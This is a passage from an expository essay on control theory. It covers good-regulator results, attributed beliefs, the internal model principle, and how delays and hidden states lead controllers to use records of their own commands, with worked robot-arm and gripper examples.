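The bound can also greatly underestimate what a controller has observed. In a milder version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged. The tutorial describes a controller that reads the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely at the start, this lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. Since ΔH(open) is 1 bit in this game, the bound implies that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, while it has 4.

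Touchette and Lloyd's result handles Thobani's golfer well. The slope of the green produces all of the reduction in entropy, so that reduction belongs to ΔH(open) and the bound does not require the putter's angle to carry any information. The result handles the bicycle less well, because the spring's length shares a lot of mutual information with the height of the ground. Mutual information measures how closely the action depends on the state, and it can be high in a controller that predicts nothing. *Proof Explained* adds that the theorem concerns knowledge of the system's state, and leaves open whether a similar result could show that a controller models the system's dynamics, meaning how states and actions lead to new states.

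According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a more general class of costs. The bound covers only a single action, however, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. That version guarantees only that *some* strategy obeys the limit. The limit can fail for other strategies because it leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action, which is where a controller's memory would matter.

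If the system is a robot's arm, the bound can require the robot's commands to carry information about the arm's position. This information is an estimate of the body's state only in a weak sense, because it can come from a live sensor reading and the robot need not store it. The bound does not show that the robot needs a model of its body, because the way the arm responds to commands is a fixed part of the problem. As with the hunter's gun, the bound covers a property such as the weight in the gripper only if one counts it as part of the unknown state.

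*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses program lengths instead of a given set of probabilities. It treats the world and the regulator as deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a string of output. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which no algorithm can compute in general, although compression software can estimate it. A regulator is good if the output is less complex with the regulator on than with it off, and Δ is the difference in bits. The regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest description of the world, and M is the number of bits saved. Ruffini starts from a prior in which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. He proves that any particular pair of world and regulator has a probability, given the output, of at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ).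 He concludes that a regulator which greatly simplifies the output very probably shares information with the world. But the bound applies to one pair at a time, and the probabilities of many unlikely pairs can add up. For example, a valve that shuts off a turbulent stream turns a complicated reading into a flat line, yet it shares almost no information with the turbulence. Any particular pattern of turbulence is improbable, but the same valve would stop a great many patterns. Thobani's objection also still applies, because the regulator need not use the information it shares. The agent's body is part of the world program, so deriving a body model requires the further assumption that the shared information is about the body.

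### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life, who study simple simulated or robotic creatures, have long known of agents that seem to manage without a model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some of the best known in his book *Vehicles*. One has two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors, each wired to slow the wheel on its own side. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light and slows its wheel more, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. Both wheels slow as it gets closer, until it stops. It finds the lamp without a map or any record of where the lamp is.

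Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that would hold even for agents like this. In their framework, the agent has internal states x and the environment has states y. The agent's state determines its action. The environment then changes and produces a sensor reading, which moves the agent to a new state. The process is deterministic and runs in discrete steps.

The *good set*, G, contains the pairs (x, y) that an observer counts as satisfactory. For a thermostat, it might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. A *regulating set*, R, is a non-empty part of G that is *forward-closed*, meaning that if the agent and environment are in R at one step, they are also in R at the next. Once in R, they stay in the good set forever. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if at least one such set exists. The agent does not have to be optimal or have full information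 about the environment.

From the regulating set they define the *belief map*

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states R pairs with x. The first section used a map of this kind to attribute beliefs to the thermostat.

These attributed beliefs should change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose someone knows only that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). She takes the agent's action, receives the sensor reading and lists the states the environment could now be in. The belief map is *consistent* if every state on her list is in ψ(x′), where x′ is the agent's new state. ψ(x′) may also contain states that are not on her list, since forgetting details is allowed.

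Virgo and colleagues prove that ψ is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed. Suppose that R is forward-closed. Each state y′ on the person's list is one that the environment reaches from some y in ψ(x) while producing the reading she received. Since (x, y) is in R, so is the next pair, (x′, y′), and y′ is therefore in ψ(x′). Now suppose that ψ is consistent, and take any pair (x, y) in R. The environment's next state, y′, will be on the person's list, so it is in ψ(x′). The pair (x′, y′) is therefore in R, so R is forward-closed.

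Since R lies within G, the observer can also read the agent as believing, at every step, that its goal is satisfied. Every good regulator in this sense therefore has an attributed model. This holds even for a doorstop, which has one internal state, one "action" and no useful sensor. Its belief is always that the environment is somewhere in R, however complicated the environment may be. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Her internal state changes with each clue, and the beliefs attributed to her would reflect what she has found out.

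Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles between these extremes. Suppose the vehicle's internal state is its pair of wheel speeds, as set by the latest sensor readings, and the good set contains every position near the lamp. When the left wheel is slower, an observer can interpret the vehicle as believing, roughly, that the lamp is to its left. Unlike the doorstop's belief, this one changes with the evidence, but it is vague and lasts only until the next reading. The vehicle otherwise relies on its shape and wiring to stay near the lamp. So the vehicles are not counterexamples to this theorem, which requires only that a model exist, even a very minimal one. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and they say much more remains to be worked out.

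Thobani lists three possible responses when a definition covers too much: find a better definition, abandon the concept, or accept that it applies more widely than expected. He chooses the first, whereas Virgo and colleagues in effect choose the third. On their account, the beliefs attributed to a controller depend on which regulating set the observer chooses. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model. Their theorem therefore does not show that a controller needs to use a model, and they do not claim that it does.

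### Regulating oneself

The good set can also restrict the agent's own states and leave the environment free. A lizard that moves between sun and shade to control its body temperature is a regulator of this kind, if its temperature counts as part of its internal state x. The theorem still gives the lizard a model of its environment rather than of itself, because ψ assigns a set of environment states to each state of the lizard. When the lizard is warm and heading for the shade, the observer interprets it as having a belief about where the shade is. Virgo and colleagues conclude that any system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment, a result they call "perhaps surprising".

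The conclusion depends heavily on their definitions. The observer asks what the agent's state implies about everything outside the agent, so the agent can never have beliefs about its own state. If only the lizard's brain counts as the agent, its body temperature becomes part of the environment and the observer can attribute beliefs about it to the brain. The brain then has an estimate of the body's state, at least in the attributed sense. Similarly, if a robot's forearm could have any of several lengths and the controller's states came to depend on its actual length, an observer who placed the arm outside the agent could attribute a body model to the controller. Virgo and colleagues regard the choice of boundary as the observer's, so the same lizard can have a self-model under one description and lack it under another.

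The imagined person needs one fact about the agent, the action it has just taken, to work out how the environment has changed. The agent doesn't have to store this action, because its rule for moving from one state to the next can already allow for it. The imagined person never has to predict what the agent will do later, so the theorem provides no model of the agent's policy. Counting part of the controller as environment would not change this, because the remaining part would have no model of itself, as in the case of attention.

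## The internal model principle of control theory

The internal model principle concerns change over time, whereas the results so far mostly concern which action, memory or belief goes with which state of the world. According to the principle, if a controller removes an error completely, and still does so after small changes in the plant, it must receive feedback about that error and contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics, the rule by which the exosystem's state changes.

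Engineers used the internal model principle long before anyone proved it. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, writes that research at Bell Telephone Laboratories had given the theory of feedback a sound basis by the 1930s. Engineers knew that with feedback alone, a controller must react very strongly to keep the error small. If the controller also contains a generator of the expected signal, the error goes to exactly zero with only a moderate reaction. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear system can reach zero error reliably only if its controller contains such a generator.

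### A bag hanging from a robot's arm

Suppose that a robot has to hold its elbow at a target angle while a bag hangs from its forearm. Let y be the error in degrees, u the command to the motor and d the push from the bag. The elbow obeys

y′ = −y + bu + d,

where y′ is the rate at which the error changes and b is the strength of the motor. The term −y represents a spring that pulls the elbow back towards its target. If d = 10 and the motor is off, the spring balances the bag at an error of 10 degrees.

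*Proportional control* makes the command a fixed multiple of the error. With b = 1 and u = −9y, the equation becomes y′ = −10y + 10, and the elbow settles at an error of 1 degree. A multiple of 99 would reduce the error to 0.1 degrees. No multiple brings the error to zero, because the command would then be zero too, and the motor would do nothing to hold up the bag.

A designer who knew the load and the motor's strength could add a constant and use u = −10 − 9y, which leaves no error. But if the motor weakened and b fell to 1/2, the same controller would leave an error of 0.91 degrees. Francis and Wonham exclude such designs by requiring that regulation still work when the plant changes.

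*Integral control* accumulates the error instead. In its simplest form, u′ = −y, so the command keeps changing as long as there is an error, and the elbow can come to rest only where the error is zero. There bu = −d, so u settles at −10. If the motor then weakens and b falls to 1/2, the bag pulls the elbow off target for a while, but the command builds up to −20 and the error returns to zero. Under proportional control, the error would have grown from 1 degree to 1.8.

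Once the error is zero, the integrator obeys u′ = 0. The push from the bag obeys d′ = 0, which fully describes the dynamics of a constant disturbance. The "internal model" is therefore a quantity that stays the same until an error changes it. Its value is −d/b, and an engineer who read −20 could not tell whether the bag was twice as heavy or the motor half as strong. The integrator holds no separate value for the motor's strength, the spring's stiffness or any other property of the arm.

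The design does depend on one fact about the arm, the direction in which the motor pushes. With the minus sign in u′ = −y, the error dies out for every positive b, but if someone wires the motor backwards, b is negative and the error grows without limit.

The integrator also has to be accurate. If it leaks, so that u′ = −y − 0.1u, the elbow settles at an error of 0.91 degrees even with the original motor. Sontag emphasises in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that Francis and Wonham's theorem concerns regulation that survives changes in the plant but not in the controller.

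### The general statement

For linear systems with many variables, the equations are:

- exosystem: w′ = Sw
- plant: x′ = Ax + Bu + Ew
- errors: e = Cx + Fw
- controller: z′ = Gz + Hm and u = Kz + Lm

Here w, x and z are lists of state variables, m lists the controller's measurements, and the capital letters are fixed matrices. Suppose the loop is stable, e goes to zero from every starting point, and both remain true after small changes in the plant's matrices. Francis and Wonham proved that the controller must then use feedback of e, and that the feedback loop must include a "suitably reduplicated" model of the exosystem's dynamics. In effect, G must reproduce the behaviour that S generates, once for each variable that has to reach zero. A bag that loads both the elbow and the shoulder therefore requires two integrators, while two bags on the elbow require only one because a single number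 can cancel their combined push.

To stay at zero error, a linear plant needs a command of the same kind as the disturbance. The elbow, for example, needs a constant command against a constant push. Changing the plant alters the size and timing of that command but not its kind. The controller must therefore be able to keep producing any signal of that kind while its error input is zero, and a linear controller can do this only if its own dynamics include those of the exosystem.

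### Disturbances that repeat

Now suppose there is no bag, but someone rocks the robot's base so that d = 10 sin t. With the motor off, the elbow swings 7.1 degrees to either side. The integral controller increases the swing to 10 degrees because its corrections arrive out of step. Keeping the error at zero would require the command −10 sin t, but an integrator's output is constant when the error is zero.

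An oscillator can produce the right command. Let u = z₁, with

z₁′ = z₂ − y and z₂′ = −z₁.

When the error is zero, these equations generate sine waves of any size and timing with the same period as the rocking. Any remaining error adjusts the size and timing until the command cancels the disturbance. This works for every positive b. If the motor loses half its strength, the command swings between −20 and 20 instead of −10 and 10.

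But if the rocking becomes 10% faster and nobody retunes the oscillator, the elbow keeps swinging by about 2.3 degrees. The controller needs accurate information about the disturbance's frequency but hardly any about the strength of its own motor. In this example it also has something close to a model that it uses, because the oscillator keeps running without input once the error is gone, and its state determines the command.

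The division between world and body is less clean for nonlinear plants. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, explain that the controller must then be able to generate the command that the plant *needs*, which may not resemble the outside signal. Suppose that the elbow's angle θ has to follow sin t and that the joint stiffens as it bends, so that θ′ = −θ − θ³ + u. The required command is cos t + sin t + sin³ t. Since

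sin³ t = (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4,

the controller needs a second oscillator that runs three times as fast as anything outside the robot. It needs this oscillator only because of how the joint stiffens. The structure of the controller therefore reflects a property of the body, although feedback can still find the size of the effect.

A joint that stiffens differently might require further oscillators. If the plant can change in arbitrary ways, no finite number of oscillators is enough. This helps to explain why, as Bin and colleagues report, no controller with finitely many state variables can guarantee zero error under arbitrary changes to a nonlinear plant. They consider it more realistic to aim for a small error.

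Bin and colleagues also apply the principle to the brain. People can follow a target by hand without delay as it moves back and forth up to twice a second. Monkeys' eyes follow complicated but regular paths with a lag of 2 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 100 when the target jumps unpredictably. They write that if the nervous system can track such targets predictively, the principle *proves* that it contains a copy of the exosystem. This goes too far, because the theorem assumes that the error vanishes, and a lag of a few milliseconds is an error. The short lags are good evidence of prediction, but that evidence comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

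### Bacteria that adapt

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising, so it drifts towards food. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling rate returns to its usual value, which biologists call *adaptation*. According to the online textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the steady tumbling rate is the same across attractant concentrations that span more than five orders of magnitude.

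Barkai, Leibler and others had shown, in theory and by experiment, that adaptation remains precise even when the amounts of the cell's signalling proteins and their reaction rates change dramatically. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) proposed that integral control explains this robustness. They proved that Barkai and Leibler's model of the cell has integral control built into its structure, and argued that any robust form of perfect adaptation needs it.

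The cell's integrator is chemical. The cell attaches methyl groups to its receptors and removes them, and the number attached stores the accumulated error. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, a later theoretical study, found that the main features of the cell's response to changes in concentration depend on this process and not on the reactions that link the receptors to the motor. Similarly, the integrator in the robot's elbow worked whether the motor was strong or weak.

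Francis and Wonham's theorem does not fit a cell very well. It requires a division into plant and controller, but a cell regulates itself. It also requires adaptation to survive arbitrary changes in the plant, including new direct connections between the chemicals outside and the motor, which would be difficult to test. In 2003 Sontag proved a version that needs neither condition. He assumed instead that the output reacts to sudden changes in the input, as the tumbling rate does. This excludes a system whose output is always zero, which would "adapt" to everything without containing an internal model. He also made some technical assumptions about the equations and required the exosystem to keep returning close to its earlier states, as constant and periodic signals do.

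Sontag concludes that one can rewrite the system's equations in two parts, one that receives the outside signal and another that receives only the output and can generate every signal to which the system adapts. In a model of *E. coli*, he considers receptors with and without bound attractant. Binding moves a receptor from one group to the other without changing the total. The total changes at a rate equal to the error, so it is an integrator.

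The integrator can be much less obvious than this. Bin and colleagues discuss a common type of biochemical circuit in which a signal u promotes two substances, x and y, and x holds back y. With all the constants set to 1, the equations are

x′ = u − x and y′ = u/x − y.

For any constant signal u, x settles at u and y settles at 1. The quantity y − log x changes at the rate 1 − y, which is the error in y, so it integrates that error even though no part of the circuit looks like an integrator. The circuit contains an integrator only in the sense that we can calculate one from its two concentrations. Sontag's theorem guarantees an internal model in this sense, which need not be a separate component that a biologist could isolate.

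### Redrawing a controller with the plant inside

The models so far have mostly been of the exosystem. The claim that a controller contains a model of its *plant* is different. Bin and colleagues place such models outside the principle because copies of the command drive them. Yet standard control algebra seems to show that every good controller of a stable plant contains a model of that plant.

Let P stand for a stable plant, which turns commands into outputs, and let C stand for a controller, which turns the difference between target and output into commands. Define

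Q = C/(1 + PC).

Rearranging this gives

C = Q/(1 − PQ).

C keeps the loop stable exactly when Q is stable. The formula for C describes a controller that contains a simulation of the plant P. The controller sends its command to both P and the simulation, and subtracts the simulated output from the measured one. It then subtracts this difference from the target and passes the result through Q. Engineers find this form useful because it is easier to search among stable Qs than among stabilising controllers.

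The cruise control described earlier shows how little this implies. Ignoring delays, its engine gives P = 10 mph per degree of throttle, and its controller multiplies the difference between the set and actual speeds by C = 10, so Q = 10/101. On the flat, the throttle is open 6.44 degrees and the car travels at 64.4 mph. The simulation in the redrawn controller predicts the same speed, so the remainder is zero. On the hill, the throttle opens to 6.93 degrees. The simulation predicts 69.3 mph, but the car travels at 64.3 mph, and the remainder of −5 mph is the effect of the hill.

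The real cruise control only multiplies a difference by ten and computes no prediction, although the redrawing lets an observer describe it as predicting the car's speed and detecting the slope. The observer could also have redrawn it with the weaker engine inside, using P = 9 and Q = 10/91, and this version would set the throttle to exactly the same positions. If the redrawing revealed what was in the device, one multiplier would contain models of two different engines. Since the observer chooses which engine to put in, the model is attributed. The cruise control would have a used model of the car only if a manufacturer built the redrawn version, with a working simulation inside.

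The same applies to the robot's elbow. One can redraw its integrator to include a model of a strong motor or a weak one, although the integrator works with both motors and contains no value for the strength of either.

### Wonham's abstract version

Wonham also developed a version of the principle without differential equations, using only sets of states and a rule that gives the next state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, have examined what it assumes. Their "environment" is the exosystem, and they list four assumptions:

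1. The environment changes by itself. The plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

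For example, suppose a dancer moves clockwise around the four corners of a stage, one corner per beat, and an automatic spotlight has to follow her. If the light misses her, it stays where it is. If it hits her, it moves one corner clockwise on the next beat. She walks into the light within three beats, and from then on it never misses. The spotlight's controller now steps around the four corners by itself, just as the dancer does.

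Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map from the states of one system to the states of another that is consistent with how both systems change over time. Letting the original system take a step and then translating its state must give the same result as translating its state and then letting the model take a step. The spotlight meets this standard, but Conant and Ashby's theorem does not guarantee that a regulator will.

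The assumption that the controller runs by itself while on target comes from error feedback, in which the controller receives no input when there is no error. Baltieri and colleagues call this assumption quite strong. If the dancer sometimes stumbled and the beam were wide enough to allow for it, the controller would have to keep reacting to her even while she was in the light. Wonham derives the assumption from robustness instead, but this requires that parameter changes can move the plant and the exosystem through all their states while the controller's state stays the same. If regulation must stay perfect throughout, the controller's next state cannot depend on theirs.

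Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption, that each environment state fixes the state of everything else, hard to motivate in practice. The assumption would fail if the spotlight hung from a stand that swayed with a three-beat rhythm of its own, because each of the dancer's corners would then occur with three different states of the stand.

Wonham and Hepburn's theorem that the controller models the environment requires all four assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues use only the first three assumptions to prove a different theorem, that the controller models the *whole system*, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself.

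The map behind this apparent self-model is only a projection. It takes a state of the whole system, such as "dancer in corner 2, beam on corner 2, controller in state 2", and keeps only "controller in state 2". The controller's model of its own state is therefore just that state. In the same sense, a wall clock models the room it hangs in, including the clock. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model trivial if the rest of the system runs independently of it, as the rest of the room does. Even when the parts interact, the projection gives the controller no way to predict its future choices except by making them, so the theorem does not provide a model of the controller's policy.

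Baltieri and colleagues also stress that the map exists outside the system, in a designer's or theorist's description. They show that one can interpret each controller state as a belief that the whole system is in one of the states corresponding to it. These beliefs change consistently over time, but observations never affect them. This is again an attributed model, and it is less capable than that of Virgo and colleagues' detective.

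### Criticisms and attempted repairs

*The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood's explanation for AI safety researchers, reduces the abstract theorem to the claim that if two systems evolve together and one of them runs by itself, they match at some level of detail. Harwood was at first puzzled that a controller running by itself should count as an example of "feedback", since it seems to be doing the opposite. The two are compatible because feedback acts only when the system is off target, and the theorem's conclusion does not cover that situation.

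Wonham's version also requires *detectability*, which roughly means that someone who knew the rules and watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the state of the environment. Harwood suggests treating this as a rule for labelling states, so that two environment states count as one if the difference between them never affects the controller. The condition is then easy to satisfy, but the match between controller and environment is less impressive, because the labelling has already removed every difference that the controller might have failed to reflect.

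Harwood also criticizes the theorem for what it leaves out. It doesn't require the controller to affect the environment. By its definition, two accurate clocks in different towns model each other, even though stopping one has no effect on the other. Thobani's rock can count as a model of the waves for the same reason. The theorem also requires a deterministic environment, since a controller that runs by itself would soon lose track of random events. Finally, it guarantees a model only of the target states, but an agent that has to *reach* a good state also needs information about the bad ones.

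One possible repair is to treat small errors as zero. This may fail when small errors build up, but a rigorous version exists for some systems. Researchers have extended Sontag's theorem to cells that adapt only approximately and shown that such cells contain an approximate model of the input.

The abstract theorem is close to a definition. If one assumes that every state in which the system remains has its own controller state, it follows almost immediately that the controller's states reproduce the system's dynamics. A more radical repair drops this assumption and instead gives the controller, in each state of the whole system, a plan that becomes its next state. An outsider who knows the plans can rule out some of the ways the system might develop. For example, if the controller plans to be in state 2 next, the whole system must move to a state in which the controller is in state 2. The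 more possibilities the plans rule out, the better the controller models the system.

This version covers bad states as well as good ones and lets the controller respond to the world. But it is again a definition rather than a theorem, and it doesn't yet connect the quality of the model with how well the controller performs. The outsider reconstructs the controller's plan as part of the system, but this does not amount to a policy model, because the outsider, not the controller, makes the inferences.

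### When the body is the disturbance

An embodied agent's body is normally part of the plant, so the internal model principle gives little support to the claim that a good controller must model its own body. For linear plants, it comes close to supporting the opposite. The robot's elbow stays on target with a motor of half the strength because the integrator does not depend on the value of that strength. Nonlinear plants are a partial exception, since the controller's form may have to reflect the form of the nonlinearity.

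A clearer exception arises when the body itself generates the disturbance, since the exosystem can be part of the body. Baltieri and colleagues quote Wonham's description of the exosystem as a "convenient fiction" that lets a designer specify which disturbances the controller has to cancel. If a person aims a rifle while breathing steadily, once every four seconds, the sights rise and fall with each breath. A linear controller that cancelled this movement completely and robustly would need an oscillator with a four-second period. That period is a property of the body, and the oscillator's position in its cycle reflects how far the current breath has progressed, so the controller would contain a small part of a body model and an estimate of the body's state. Similarly, if the spotlight's controller had to compensate for the swaying of the stand, its states would have to reflect the stand's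 rhythm as well as the dancer's.

The same reasoning could show that an agent needs a model of its own policy, or knowledge that it is an AI, only if the disturbance depended on the agent's future choices or on its developers. Disturbances from a bag, a rocking base or a breath depend on neither.

Suppose a robot's camera bobs twice a second as the robot walks. If a separate circuit sets the pace, the camera's controller can treat the gait as an exosystem and cancel the bobbing with an oscillator. But if the same controller also decides how fast to walk, the disturbance depends on its own commands, and the theorem no longer applies. When the robot speeds up, the oscillator has the wrong period and the image starts to shake. Bin and colleagues describe adaptive controllers that can estimate an unknown exosystem from the errors it causes, but this takes time. The controller could predict the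 new rhythm from its own command to walk faster, before the first quicker step, but the internal model principle does not require it to keep a record of that command.

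## Why delays and hidden states call for a record of one's own commands

The argument from delay comes closer to requiring a command record than any of the theorems so far, because a controller with no record of its recent commands may repeat them before their effects appear.

### A gripper on a slow link

Suppose a robot slides a gripper along a rail. The controller reads the gripper's distance from its target, x, correctly at every step, but its commands travel over a slow link and take effect two steps late:

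x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−2).

The gripper starts 10 cm from the target with no commands pending. Without the delay, the rule u = −x would bring it to the target in one step. With the delay, its successive positions in cm are 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40. The controller commands a move of −10, measures no change, and commands the same move twice more. The first command brings the gripper to the target, and the other two carry it to −20. The controller then overcorrects in the same way, and the swings keep growing.

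The cure is to subtract the moves that the controller has ordered but not yet seen:

u(t) = −[x(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)].

The first command is again −10. At the next step the gripper is still at 10, but a move of −10 is on its way, so the controller sends zero. The gripper reaches the target at step 3 and stays there. If someone knocks it 5 cm further away just before step 1, the controller sends an extra −5 and the gripper arrives at step 4.

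A controller without memory can also succeed if its corrections are small enough. Let u = −gx, where g is a fixed gain. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, restates a result of Levin and May and of Kuruklis that, with a delay of k steps, the error shrinks to zero exactly when g lies between 0 and 2 cos(kπ/(2k+1)). The upper limit is about 0.618 for a delay of two steps and 0.15 for a delay of ten. With a two-step delay and g = 0.2, the gripper's position runs 10, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2.4, 1.2, 0.4, then stays within 0.4 cm of the target. This may be good enough, but at this delay no fixed gain makes the error shrink by more than about a third per step in the long run.

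Another controller could send −x at every third step and nothing in between. It would need only a counter, and the gripper would again reach the target at step 3. After the 5 cm knock, though, the gripper would reach the target at step 6 instead of step 4. The counter still contains some information about recent commands, because it shows whether one may not have taken effect yet.

Slowness does more harm when the plant is unstable, like a tipping pole. Suppose x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t−2), with a greater than 1. A fixed gain can stabilize this plant only if a is below 1.5, by a more general theorem of Kuruklis that Niamsup and Lenbury (2008) quote in *The Asymptotic Stability of xₙ₊₁ − a²xₙ₋₁ + bxₙ₋ₖ = 0*. If a = 2, a controller that remembers its commands can calculate the position two steps ahead, 4x(t) + 2u(t−2) + u(t−1), and send −2 times the result. The position then runs 10, 20, 40, 0.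 A controller that only counted steps could send −8x at every third step and do equally well until something disturbed the plant. A badly timed knock of 1 cm would then grow to 16 cm, compared with 4 cm under the controller with the full record.

The fast response therefore needs information about pending commands. Suppose a device matches the subtracting controller for every possible sequence of readings, but its memory could be in the same state after two histories that left different commands pending. Given the same readings from then on, the device would send the same commands in both cases. But the subtracting controller would send different commands. If the pending commands have different totals, its next command differs, and if the totals match but the individual commands differ, the command after that differs. So the device's memory must determine both pending commands.

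It need not store them as a list of commands, however. The same rule can be written in terms of readings alone,

u(t) = −[x(t) − x(t−1) + x(t−3) − x(t−4) + …],

with the sum going back to the start. A device built this way would keep a long record of what it had seen and no separate record of what it had done.

### Smith's predictor

The *Smith predictor*, which Otto J. M. Smith proposed in 1957, is a standard design for such problems. *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) explains that it lets a designer choose a controller as if there were no delay. One can picture it as two simulations of the plant that both receive the controller's commands. One responds immediately and the other after the delay, so the difference between their outputs is the effect still to come from commands already sent. The predictor adds this difference to the measured output and passes the sum to the ordinary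 controller. For the gripper, the difference is u(t−1) + u(t−2), which gives the subtracting rule again.

A Smith predictor with working simulations contains a model of its plant and uses it. If the plant is a robot's arm, the model is of the robot's own body, and it has to be fairly accurate. If the gripper's motor is half as strong as the rule assumes, the error halves every three steps instead of vanishing. If the motor is twice as strong, the gripper jumps between 10 and −10 forever. The integrator that held up the bag had no such upper limit on the motor's strength, but it also had no delay.

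Smith's original design fails on most unstable plants because no choice of controller inside it can stabilize the loop. Later versions avoid the problem by adding up only the effects of commands sent within the last delay period.

Mirkin also derives the rule without appealing to prediction. He treats the pending commands as part of the plant's state and notes that the controller can always know these commands because they are "generated by us". Ordinary feedback then gives one weight to the measured position and one to each pending command. The weighted sum is a prediction when there is a single delay, but it may not be interpretable as one when there are several different delays. Whether such a controller "predicts" therefore depends partly on how we describe it, but it uses its past commands either way.

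### Decisions based on old observations

A similar result holds for a *Markov decision process*, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. If the agent sees each state k steps late, it can still act optimally using the last state it has observed and the k actions it has taken since. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) use this known result in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) credits the construction to Bertsekas and to Altman and Nain.

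This summary works because applying the recorded actions one at a time, starting from the observed state, gives the probability of every possible present state. Earlier history cannot improve on these probabilities, because it affects the present only through the observed state. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the same summary works whether the delay is in observing or in acting.

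A full record of actions is sufficient but not always necessary, because some problems allow a shorter summary. If each action's outcome is certain, the agent can work out the present state exactly and choose its next action from that alone. But Walsh and colleagues prove that in the worst case the agent must treat every combination of observed state and recorded actions separately. With four possible actions and a delay of ten steps, there are over a million action sequences for each observed state.

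They also compared several kinds of learning agent in a W-shaped maze, where the agent started in a random cell and had to leave through the top of the middle branch. Agents that treated the old observation as current had trouble telling when to start going up and kept alternating between the outer branches. At longer delays, even the best of them did much worse than an agent that moved at random. An agent that learned the maze's rules and simulated its recent actions soon became optimal at every delay tested, up to ten steps. An agent that waited for each observation to catch up did well but lost time.

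The results were different in Mountain Car, where the agent drives a car to the top of a hill. The best agent without a record of its actions did almost as well as the simulating agent at many delays, because each action changes the car's position and speed only slightly. As with the gripper, the value of the record depends on how much can change before the next observation arrives.

An agent can use its past actions without keeping them as a list. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes systems that learn a compact encoding of the history, because long lists slow learning. An engineer who inspected such a system might find no component that corresponds to a command record.

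### When the sensors do not show the whole state

Commands also carry information when there is no delay but the sensors don't measure the whole state. Suppose a camera shows a puck at 10 cm and, one step later, at 8 cm, so it was moving at −2 cm per step. If the controller has just given it a push that adds 1 cm per step to its velocity, it is now moving at −1 cm per step, but no picture shows this yet. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, describe the general method of calculating the hidden state from past readings and commands.

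If the readings are noisy, engineers usually build an *observer*, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, define as a dynamic system that takes in the plant's inputs and outputs and estimates its state. For the gripper without its delay, the observer and controller could be

x̂(t+1) = a·x̂(t) + b·u(t) + L[y(t) − x̂(t)] and u(t) = −K·x̂(t).

Here x̂ is the estimated position and y is the noisy reading. The number a describes how the position carries over from one step to the next, b is the strength of the motor, L sets how far each reading corrects the estimate, and K sets how strongly the controller reacts. This design includes an estimate of the body's state (x̂), a small model of the body (a and b), and a copy of the latest command (u).

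Let a = b = 1, K = 0.5 and L = 0.4. If the estimate is 10 and the reading is 12, the controller sends the command −5. The observer predicts a position of 5 and adds 0.4 times the difference of 2 between the reading and the old estimate, so the new estimate is 5.8.

If the gripper and the estimate both start at 10 and there is no noise, the gripper's distance from the target halves at every step when the observer includes the command. If the observer leaves the command out, its estimate lags behind and the gripper overshoots to −7.

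But the command is always −0.5 times the estimate, so an engineer can substitute it into the first equation:

x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) − 0.5x̂(t) + 0.4y(t) − 0.4x̂(t) = 0.1x̂(t) + 0.4y(t).

With an estimate of 10 and a reading of 12, this also gives 5.8. The two versions always send the same command, but the shorter one receives no copy of its command and contains neither a nor b. They are combined in the number 0.1, which equals a − bK − L. A plant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 would also give 0.1, so nobody could work out the motor's strength from the finished device. In *Actuator saturation and anti wind-up*, Johansson carries out the same reduction for observers with any number of variables.

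The estimate still depends on what the controller has done, because 0.1 already accounts for the command. A record in this form is very different from a separate part identifiable as the controller's model of itself. If the noise is mild, the controller could drop the estimate too and send −0.5y.

### When a separate copy is worth keeping

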